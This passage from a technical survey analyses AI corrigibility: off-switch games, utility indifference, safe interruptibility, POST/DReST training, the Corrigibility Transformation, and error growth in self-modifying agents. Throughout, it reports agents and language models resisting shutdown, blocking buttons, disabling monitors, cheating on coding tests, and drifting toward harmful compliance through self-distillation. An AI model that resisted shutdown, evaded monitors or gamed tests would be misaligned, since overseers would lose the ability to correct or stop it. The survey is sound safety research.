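The original game lasts one round, so a robot that switches itself off gives up only its current plan. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth 1, but does not know these values at the start. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is not worth taking. But 99 rounds remain and the other action may be good, so instead of shutting down, the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next.

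If the robot thinks the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, staying on is worth 49.5 and shutting down is worth 0. Most margins in the one-round game are narrow enough for a little noise to affect the outcome, but this one is so wide that even a very noisy robot would stay on.

Freedman and Gleave's fix is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human who knows of a better action will say "wait", so an order to shut down means that nothing the robot could do is worthwhile. The robot then has no reason to stay on. The fix works only if the robot trusts the human to choose correctly between "wait" and shutdown.

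This trust is harder to justify in longer games, where people have to judge long plans and make more mistakes than they do with single actions. A robot that knows this has more reason to ignore their orders. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human should approve only plans in which the robot asks again before each small, simple action. The human would then rarely make mistakes, but would have to answer a question at every step.

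Answering questions takes time and effort. If each question lowers utility by c, the robot in the ±10 example should ask only if 10(1 − x − p) is greater than c. At x = 0.9 and p = 0.05, asking is worth 0.5 before subtracting c, so the robot should not ask if c is 0.6. Breaking plans into smaller steps reduces p, but the robot then asks more often and loses c each time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also shows that if asking lowers utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never waits, even for a perfectly rational human.

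Freedman and Gleave found some reassurance in how their robots failed. The robots usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. This may be enough to prevent an immediate catastrophe. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and call for research into what counts as approximate corrigibility and how much safety it would provide. However, their examples assume that the robot interprets a rejection roughly correctly, whereas Carey's faulty robot carries out the plan the human is trying to stop.

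### When each side knows something the other does not

A robot can have good reason to bypass the human even if the human is rational, the robot's beliefs are accurate, and asking is free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for version 1.0, or the modern type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

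| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. This is because legacy code does little damage on the wrong system, and a human who cannot tell which code they are approving would block it on the right system.

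Communication solves the problem in this example. If the assistant can tell the human which type of code it has, the human can allow only the two compatible combinations, for an average payoff of 2. In general, the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed.

Partial improvements in what the human knows can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but should run one of the two types of code without asking if the human sees the whole number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human can no longer stop that type of code. Similarly, a slightly larger set of messages can change the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

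In these games, the assistant can also reveal information by waiting. If it asks only about modern code, the human can infer from the question that the code is modern. A human who misses this inference can be worse off with better information about their own situation, and the assistant may then have an incentive to keep them less informed. The signal would also be less reliable if the assistant sometimes waited by mistake. In the file example this would not matter, because the human should give the same answers whether or not they make the inference.

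The paper's results describe optimal play, and the paper notes that algorithms that fail to find the best policies may behave differently. Optimal play is also not always desirable, because the payoffs may leave out things people care about, such as keeping the ability to intervene. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs may then be acting against people's wishes.

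## Shutdown designs and how much error they tolerate

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is unsure what people want, so its margin in favour of deferring shrinks as it learns more about this. Other designs build acceptance of shutdown into the agent's goal or training, and they differ greatly in how much error they tolerate. Some leave the agent no margin, some give it a margin equal to what it would lose by resisting, and some let designers choose the margin.

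### What designers want from a corrigible agent

Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates their requirements as five criteria. A corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button, and none to press it itself or get it pressed. Any agents it builds must also accept shutdown. As long as the button has not been pressed, it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can.

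Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the rule against seeking shutdown exists because an agent that wants to be shut down may behave badly on purpose.

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that helps explain why these criteria are hard to meet. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a version in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, most of them familiar assumptions about rational choice, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and reliably tries to cause one if it prefers a press.

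Like the off-switch theorem, this one gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. Suppose an agent values running at 10 and being shut down at 2, and can lower the chance that the button is pressed from 50 to 10 percent by blocking it. Blocking raises the agent's expected value by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. If the agent valued shutdown at 9.9, blocking would raise it by only 0.04. An optimal agent blocks the button in both cases if blocking has no downside. A noisily rational agent at temperature 1 blocks it 96 percent of the time in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

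An imperfect agent does not always follow its incentives. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) looks instead at what a trained policy does. A policy does not resist shutdown if it leads the agent into a shutdown state that the agent cannot leave, even if the agent could have avoided that state by acting differently.

### Utility indifference

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed. His method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as continuing to run. For the agent that values running at 10 and shutdown at 2, the correction is 8. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it.

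If blocking the button is free, the margin is therefore zero, and even an optimal agent may block it. In general,

margin = cost of blocking − (reduction in the chance of a press) × (shortfall in the correction).

Suppose the correction is 7.5 and blocking the button would again lower the chance of a press by 0.4. The agent gains 0.2 by blocking, so it blocks the button whenever doing so loses it less than 0.2 in other ways. If the correction is 8.5, the agent has an equally strong reason to cause a press.

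If the agent calculates the correction from its own estimates of the two options, an error in those estimates changes both sides equally and cancels out. Errors upset the balance when the correction is out of date or when designers estimate it separately.

Even a perfect correction gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, because, as Soares and colleagues showed, an indifferent agent behaves as if shutdown were impossible. It would use the button's wiring for something else if it could gain 0.01 by doing so. Nayebi adds that indifference does not ensure that the agent is honest or that the agents it builds will accept shutdown.

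### Safe interruptibility

In a 2016 paper, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that are still learning. If an operator often interrupts a robot in one place, the robot may learn to avoid that place. They call a learning method safely interruptible if interruptions do not have this effect in the long run.

Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both estimate how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

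Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a robot can reach its charging station through a corridor or by a detour that takes one step longer. Arriving earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the corridor, an operator stops the robot half the time, and it then earns nothing. Q-learning values the corridor by the best next action, which is to keep going, so it gives the corridor a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Sarsa also counts the forced stops, so it gives the corridor a value of only 4.5, and the robot learns to take the detour. Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa to use the action the robot would have taken without the interruption, so the interruptions no longer teach it to avoid the corridor.

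This removes the robot's incentive to avoid interruptions but does not give it an incentive to accept them. The corridor has a margin of 0.9 over the detour only because it is shorter. At temperature 1, the robot would still take the detour 29 percent of the time, and if both routes were equally long, it might settle on either.

Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment by Jan Leike and others that fits this analysis. An agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. A2C adjusts the agent's policy directly, and safe interruptibility does not work with methods that do this. Even with a suitable method, an agent that was never rewarded for avoiding shutdown may still avoid it in new situations. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves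 out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi gives the agent a direct reason to defer, which does not depend on what it thinks of the plan. The agent plays a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which it can also send the human a message. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

| Utility | What earns a high score | Range | Example weight |
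|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human, not acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | α₁ = 12 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off switch as usable as before | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 8 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Leaving other possible goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 4 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

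The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety failure. Three gaps measure this:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (for failing to wait)

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (for lying)

Δ₃ = −c_min × α₄ − 2Bα₅ (for avoidable impact)

Here c_min is the smallest penalty an avoidable impact can incur. The second weight does not appear in any of the gaps because an agent that waits never disables the switch.

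Theorem 1 shows that if all three gaps are positive, an optimal agent always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and does its task as well as those limits allow. This holds however often the human errs and whatever each side knows, so it covers cases where an agent in the ordinary game would bypass the human. The theorem assumes that the human's decision takes effect automatically, so it does not cover an agent that waits and then disobeys. The agent may still do harm if the human approves bad plans.

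Theorem 2 covers agents with two kinds of error. The planning error is the most expected utility that the agent's policy loses compared with the best policy. The model error is the largest difference, over all possible histories, between the weighted sum the agent has learned and the correct one. Then

chance of failure in one round ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

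The proof applies the earlier limit, ε divided by the margin, to each of the three kinds of failure and adds the results. For each kind, the margin is its gap and ε is the expression in brackets.

If B = 1, c_min = −1 and the weights are those in the table, the gaps are 6, 6 and 2, so C is about 0.83. With a planning error of 0.05 and a model error of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.83 × 0.09, or 7.5 percent per round. Avoidable impact contributes the most, 4.5 percentage points, because its gap is the smallest. If we measure the planning error by the utility the agent has learned, a factor of two for the model error is enough, which lowers the limit to 5.8 percent.

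An agent that failed at the 7.5 percent limit would almost certainly fail at least once in a hundred rounds. Many agents would fail much less often. With a gap of 6, a noisily rational agent at temperature 1 chooses acting over waiting at most 0.25 percent of the time. In the off-switch game, a robot that was 98 percent sure of its plan chose acting over waiting 45 percent of the time. Nayebi's margin does not shrink as the agent grows more confident, because waiting has value of its own.

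### Can anyone measure the model error?

According to Nayebi, the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating the five utilities accurately. But machine learning usually measures average error, and the paper's abstract mentions mean squared error. The theorems instead limit the error in the worst possible history.

Mean squared error and worst-case error can be very different. Suppose the learned sum is exactly right in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely histories and wrong by 10 in the other. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, but its worst-case error is 10, and the upper bound on the chance of failure exceeds 100 percent. Testers cannot check every history. An agent that searches for high scores will also tend to find the histories in which the learned score is too high, much as KataGo's opponent found the positions that KataGo misjudged.

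The proof needs only a weaker condition on the average error, taken over the histories that the agent's own policy produces and over those it would produce with each kind of failure removed. Testers could estimate these averages by sampling, but they would have to repeat the sampling whenever the agent or its surroundings changed. They would also need to know the correct scores, and while it is easy to check whether an agent waited, it can be very hard to check whether everything it said was true.

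The weights also magnify errors. If each of the five learned utilities may be off by 0.01, the weighted sum may be off by 0.31, which again pushes the limit above 100 percent. To keep the total error within 0.01, each utility would have to be accurate to about 0.0003. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help, since it would widen the gaps and magnify the errors by the same factor.

### Many rounds

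Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, in which the agent may also create other agents that share its utilities. An action can now affect every later round, so each gap must be larger than anything the agent could gain in the future. With B = 1, the condition is

each gap > 2 × (sum of the weights) × γ / (1 − γ).

The example weights add up to 31, and the smallest gap is 2, so γ must be below 1/32. The next round would then matter to the agent about 3 percent as much as the present one. Choosing other weights cannot raise this limit much. The third gap is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9 for any choice of weights. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3, but that calculation raises the fourth weight without accounting for the three larger weights that must stay above it. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping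 rewards but does not work out how this would change the gaps.

The limit on failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each added round. The theorem measures planning error from the start of the run, when later rounds count for very little, so an agent can behave badly in those rounds and add almost nothing to its measured error. With γ = 0.01 and the same errors as before, the limit is about 10 percent for one round and far above 100 percent for two.

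Theorem 3 also guarantees that the agent will benefit people on balance, but only if the task utility is at its maximum in every round, which permits no error. For imperfect agents, Nayebi's useful result is therefore the limit for a single round.

Someone might also tamper with an agent so that it no longer has the five utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent will ever violate the criteria. Testers can check a limited number of steps by running many simulations. But the test in the proof declares an agent safe if its estimated failure rate is below 25 percent, so an agent that failed in one run out of ten would usually pass.

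### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer three coins in ten steps to two coins in ten steps, but it has no preference between either of these and any run of twenty steps. Thornley and colleagues call this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run.

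Having no preference differs from being exactly indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one will prefer the long one if a single coin is added to it. A POST agent still has no preference after the coin is added, so it can tolerate small errors in value that would give an agent with utility indifference a preference.

In the real world, an action usually changes the chances of several run lengths. Thornley argues that a POST agent meeting some further conditions will behave as if it could not affect those chances. It would add up how well it would do at each possible length and ignore how likely each length is.

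Suppose such an agent can resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of a short run, worth 5, and a 10 percent chance of a long run, worth 10. Resisting swaps the two chances but lowers the value of each run by 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility gets 5.5 by allowing shutdown and 9.4 by resisting, so it resists. The POST agent adds the values of the two runs, which gives 5 + 10 = 15 for allowing shutdown and 4.9 + 9.9 = 14.8 for resisting, so it allows shutdown.

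The POST agent's margin is only 0.2, which is what it loses by resisting, summed over the two lengths. At temperature 1, it would resist 45 percent of the time. The margin would be smaller if the agent lost less by resisting, and zero if it lost nothing.

Hudson objects that an agent of this kind treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were guaranteed. It might therefore keep preparing to run for a long time, even though it will almost certainly be shut down.

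### Training agents to be neutral

To train agents to meet POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, which falls each time an agent repeats the same run length. The agent plays the same small game many times. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, and k is the number of available lengths. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes short and long runs equally rewarding.

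Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent, which can choose a long or a short run, has chosen the long one ten times in a row. In the eleventh round, its reward is multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.69 if it chooses the short one. It would do best to alternate, but it cannot remember earlier rounds, so it has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each run.

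They measure this with two scores. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses each equally often, 0.75 when it chooses one about 79% of the time and the other 21%, and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and a language model, using grids and questions that the agents had not seen in training.

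| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one familiar grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The networks trained with DReST were more useful on new grids, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. But a neutrality of 0.75 is an average over many grids, so it could mean a 79–21 split in every grid, or an even split in three quarters of them and a fixed choice in the rest. In the second case, the agent would break POST completely in a quarter of the grids.

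### What near-neutrality guarantees

DReST does not need a precise value of m. When Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and made one run worth anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5. They argue that a moderately biased choice is good enough, because an agent that could pick the long run outright but leaves the choice to a biased coin would be foolish to spend resources biasing the coin further.

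This argument depends on why the agent chooses at random. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another only if it always chooses the first. By that definition, a noisily rational agent has no preferences. If it values a long run 0.1 more than a short one, it can look as undecided as the earlier agent that slightly preferred to disable its off switch. At temperature 1, it scores 0.998 for neutrality. But if later training made it less noisy, it might start to give something up to get longer runs. Continued training with DReST would work against this, because it lowers the reward for always choosing the same length.

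Near-neutrality therefore shows that any preference about run length is small compared with the agent's noise. A better test is whether the agent will give something up to influence its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues gave language models a choice between an option with more expected reward but less human oversight, and one that kept oversight and was better for any given run length. A fully neutral agent would always choose the second. Models with ordinary training chose the first option, which meant influencing the overseer, in 91 percent of cases, and models trained with DReST chose it in 47 percent.

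A post about later experiments, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that DReST lowered the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 percent in a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 percent in a Llama model. The share of questions on which this was the model's most likely choice fell much further, from 59 to 1 percent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 percent for Llama. Most of the remaining interference would therefore disappear if the models always gave their most likely answer. If a model instead samples its answers according to these probabilities, a 30 percent chance of interfering on each occasion gives it a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten occasions.

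Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and uses the extra time to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. It can still get a perfect usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length. With two equally likely lengths, the agent can miss up to half the coins it could have collected, and with more lengths it can miss a larger share.

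Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They expect a neutral agent in the real world to work like one that cannot influence when it will be shut down, so it could still be very useful, but they have not yet tested this. Thorstad doubts that any loss of usefulness is necessary, since an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent shutdown request as a reason to stop. This argument is weakest for agents with badly wrong goals, the agents for which Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence.

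### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's method changes almost any goal so that the agent accepts corrections, including shutdown. The agent is given the ability to refuse any correction without penalty. It estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all corrections. Its new reward for an action is that estimate, plus a bonus δ if it accepts corrections. The agent receives this reward before the action takes effect and cares only about the immediate reward, so it gains nothing later by protecting its goal.

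In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 8. On the way, it crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the signal. If the direct route takes six steps and the detour to the button makes it ten, the options are worth:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
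| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 19.2 | 27.2 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by going directly and accepting shutdown. Accepting always beats refusing by a margin of δ, even when the agent's estimates are wrong, because the same estimate appears in both rewards. Designers can therefore make this margin as wide as they like.

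The margin against disabling the signal beforehand is less secure. Here it is 4.4, which comes entirely from the reward the agent loses by taking four extra steps. With a detour of one step, it would be 1.2, and an error of that size in the agent's estimates could reverse the choice. If the agent lost no reward by disabling the signal, even an optimal agent might do it. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that interfering with corrections always reduces the agent's reward.

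Hudson's theorems cover only optimal policies and give no limit on how often an imperfect agent will fail. Hudson argues informally that corrigible behaviour is likely even in an agent that does not maximise its reward, because training always rewards accepting a correction more than refusing it and never reinforces taking a loss to avoid correction. Hudson does not show how likely it is.

The experiments support the argument. In 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown about 90 percent of the time, nearly every time the signal came, while agents with other rewards did so less than 10 percent of the time. When Hudson simply made refusal impossible, agents pressed the button that disabled the signal in 63 to 80 percent of runs. During testing, all these agents took their most likely action every time, so the results leave out the random errors a noisier agent would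 make.

Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when told only to pass the tests, and 1 percent of the time when given the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat in 92 percent of cases, because the method makes agents accept correction without improving the goal that needs correcting.

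## Small errors in agents that can modify themselves

The shutdown designs above work only while the agent keeps the goal or training that makes it accept shutdown. An agent that can change its own program might lose these safeguards, even without access to its source code. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Tětek and colleagues add that an agent could change itself indirectly, such as by influencing the people who control it.

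### Why an optimal agent can safely rewrite itself

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has one part that acts on the world and another that picks the policy the agent will use at the next step. That policy then chooses the next action, including the policy for the step after that. The agent can switch to any policy that has a name, such as any computer program, and the switch itself neither earns nor loses utility.

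Whether this freedom does harm depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose a chess program earns reward by winning, and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whichever utility function it will have by then, so it makes the change. An "ignorant" agent doesn't consider how such changes affect its later moves, so it is indifferent to the change and may ruin its play by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win, and judges that outcome by its current utility function, so it doesn't make the change.

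Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the current policy is optimal and a possible successor would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a lower expected utility than the current policy, and an optimal agent rejects it. Any successor it chooses must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies to the next choice.

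The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess board's software so that it reports a win. Protecting its goal also makes the agent resist people who want to correct a mistake in that goal.

An imperfect agent may accept a worse successor when the difference in value is small, whereas an optimal agent would still reject it. Discounting can make the difference in value very small even between a good successor and a terrible one.

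### How a small error can grow

Tětek and colleagues kept the same model but assumed only that the agent is ε-optimal at the first step. They then calculated how much of the utility still available at step t the agent could lose:

largest expected loss from step t onwards = min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

This loss is measured from step t, without discounting for the steps before it. To prove the limit ε / γ^(t−1), suppose the agent will lose δ from step t onwards because of how it has rewritten itself. Discounted to the first step, that loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. Since the agent is ε-optimal at the first step, this amount is at most ε, so δ is at most ε / γ^(t−1). The other limit, 1 / (1 − γ), is the most utility an agent can collect.

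With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01 at the first step and about 0.027 at step 101. It grows by about 1 percent per step and doubles every 69 steps. After about 917 steps it reaches 100, the most the agent could still earn.

An agent can come very close to this limit. In an example from the paper, the right action always earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0. At each step, the agent's current program takes an action and installs the next program. The first 917 programs take the right action, and all later ones take the wrong action. Discounted to the first step, the utility lost from step 918 onwards is 0.99^917 × 100, or about 0.0099. The first program is therefore 0.01-optimal, even though it leads to permanent failure. If the wrong action were disabling an off switch, testers would not see it happen in the first 917 steps.

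An agent that is 0.01-optimal in every situation and cannot rewrite itself would avoid this failure. By step 500, the coming loss counts for about 1.5, far above the 0.01 limit, so the agent would have to change course. By then, the self-modifying agent has already replaced the program that met this standard. If someone restored the original program at step 918, the agent would behave perfectly for another 917 steps.

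Greater accuracy only delays the problem. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, postpones total failure by 458 steps. An agent that discounts more heavily can fail much sooner. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it can lose everything after about 66 steps.

These limits apply to the average loss over everything that might happen, so an unlucky agent can fail much earlier. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of some unusual first observation, and the agent adopts a successor that will act badly forever if it sees that observation. The expected loss at the first step is again only 0.0099, but if the observation occurs, the agent loses everything from step 2 onwards.

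### Why errors in knowledge do not grow

The theorem about optimal agents also covers an agent with a slightly wrong goal, wrong beliefs or too much impatience, as long as it chooses perfectly by its own standards. Such an agent never adopts a successor that is worse by those standards. For example, a delivery robot that gives too little weight to broken parcels would refuse either to reduce that weight further or to correct it. Its mistake therefore stays the same size, and Tětek and colleagues proved that the largest possible loss, which is 2ε / (1 − γ) for a wrong goal, is the same at every step.

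The following table gives the upper limits on the loss when the correct discount factor is 0.99, out of a possible 100:

| Error | Step 1 | Step 101 | Step 501 | Step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses badly, losing up to 0.01 in total at the first step | 0.01 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
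| Uses a discount factor of 0.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

Errors of choice are worse than wrong beliefs only in that they can grow over time. An agent with wrong beliefs may do almost as badly from the start as an agent with errors of choice can do after 917 steps. The ε in the first row is also a much stricter standard, because it covers the agent's whole future, whereas the errors in the next two rows can recur at every step.

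Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent with all of these faults at once loses at most the sum of the four limits. Without self-modification, the part of the loss due to poor choices would stay at ε.

### How much the worst case tells us

The agent that fails after 917 steps is artificial, and Tětek and colleagues stress that other ε-optimal agents need not do so badly. Much depends on how the agent errs. Suppose a noisily rational agent must choose between a successor that always works and one that fails forever after step 917. The working successor is better by 0.0099, so the agent chooses almost at random at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.001 it picks the bad successor only about once in 20,000 choices.

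Both papers assume that an agent can change itself in any way at any time. This strengthens the reassuring theorem, because an optimal agent that doesn't misuse unlimited freedom won't misuse limited freedom either. But it weakens the warning about imperfect agents, because a real agent may be unable to make the changes that would ruin it. Tětek and colleagues reply that in a complex world, an agent with limited means of changing itself might still achieve almost any change given enough time.

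The result also depends on discounting, which Tětek and colleagues call "the culprit". Measured with its own discounting, the agent never loses more than ε. The loss matters to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does, and they may have introduced discounting only to make planning easier. If the run has a fixed length and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the same proof shows that the expected loss never exceeds ε. But the agent would then have to plan the whole run accurately, which may be too hard. Discounting that isn't exponential either makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time or has to depend on the date.

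An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open, and note that the agent's reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates how self-distrust can be useful. In its example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its choices. If the robot assumes that it will always act as planned, it will keep going back into those rooms.

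An agent can also do worse by trusting itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims well wants to reach a nearby island, but isn't certain it would choose to swim once in the water. If reaching the island is worth 1 and drowning is worth −100, the agent stays put whenever it thinks there is more than about a 1 percent chance that it would choose to sink, so it never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

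### Drift in models that learn from themselves

Language models can become less safe when they learn repeatedly from their own output. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested two open 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests. At the start, both refused or answered safely every time. The researchers then added a harmless cue to each request, such as the word "Excellent", and trained the model to respond without the cue as it would have with it. The updated model then served as the teacher for the next round.

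Both models gradually became willing to help with harmful requests that were not in the training set. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe questions, Qwen3's compliance rate rose from 31 to 97 percent and Phi-4's from 26 to 94 percent. Their performance on mathematics and instruction-following did not suffer, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change. The researchers chose the round that produced these figures because compliance was especially high on a separate set of test questions. With enough further training, the models produced nonsense.

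The direction of the drift depended on the cue, so the drift was not just an accumulation of random errors. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a harmless cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the shift. This would also explain why the effect was stronger in larger models, which respond more to cues. Harmless requests caused the drift when an algorithm had selected them for that purpose, but not when they were chosen at random.

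The experiment shows that a sequence of small changes can remove a safeguard when each round builds on the last and nothing pulls the model back towards the original. It does not test the theorem about ε-optimal agents, because the researchers, not the models, decided how each successor would learn, and the procedure did not discount the future.

An agent's behavior can drift even if its underlying model doesn't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. These problems affected even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

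*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that revises both an agent and its own method of improving that agent. Faulty test tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a web security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds with clean tests. Pu and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether safety requirements survive when a language-model system revises its own improvement process many times.

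### Checking and correcting successors

One safeguard is to require proof that a change is beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that this will raise its expected utility. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure can correctly certify improvements in every case. The difficulty comes from programs whose behaviour depends on their own description, such as a modified program that runs the certifier on itself and performs badly only if the certifier approves it. Certification becomes possible if the system considers a finite set of changes and tests them for a limited time.

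Even a proven gain may not last. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that adopt any change they can prove will immediately raise their utility. Such a change might help an agent fit its existing data by letting it represent many more patterns. But if the agent can fit almost any pattern, a good fit no longer shows that what it has learned will hold for new data.

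Tests can stop small losses from accumulating if they compare each version with a fixed standard. If a test allows each version to be 1 percent worse than the one before, a hundred versions can lose 63 percent of the original performance, whereas a test that allows each version to be 1 percent worse than the original limits the total loss to 1 percent. Pu and colleagues describe one method, ReSI, that accepts a new model only if it still meets standards for helpfulness and instruction-following set relative to the initial model. The models in that study went through only one to three accepted rounds. The standard must also stay fixed. In another study they cite, researchers let an evaluation method change along with the skills it was meant to judge, and without fixed reference points it ended up passing almost everything.

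*SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring self-improving systems with a "goal drift" index that combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of their output. The index could detect gradual changes like those in the language models, but it would give no warning of an agent that behaves perfectly for 917 steps and then fails.

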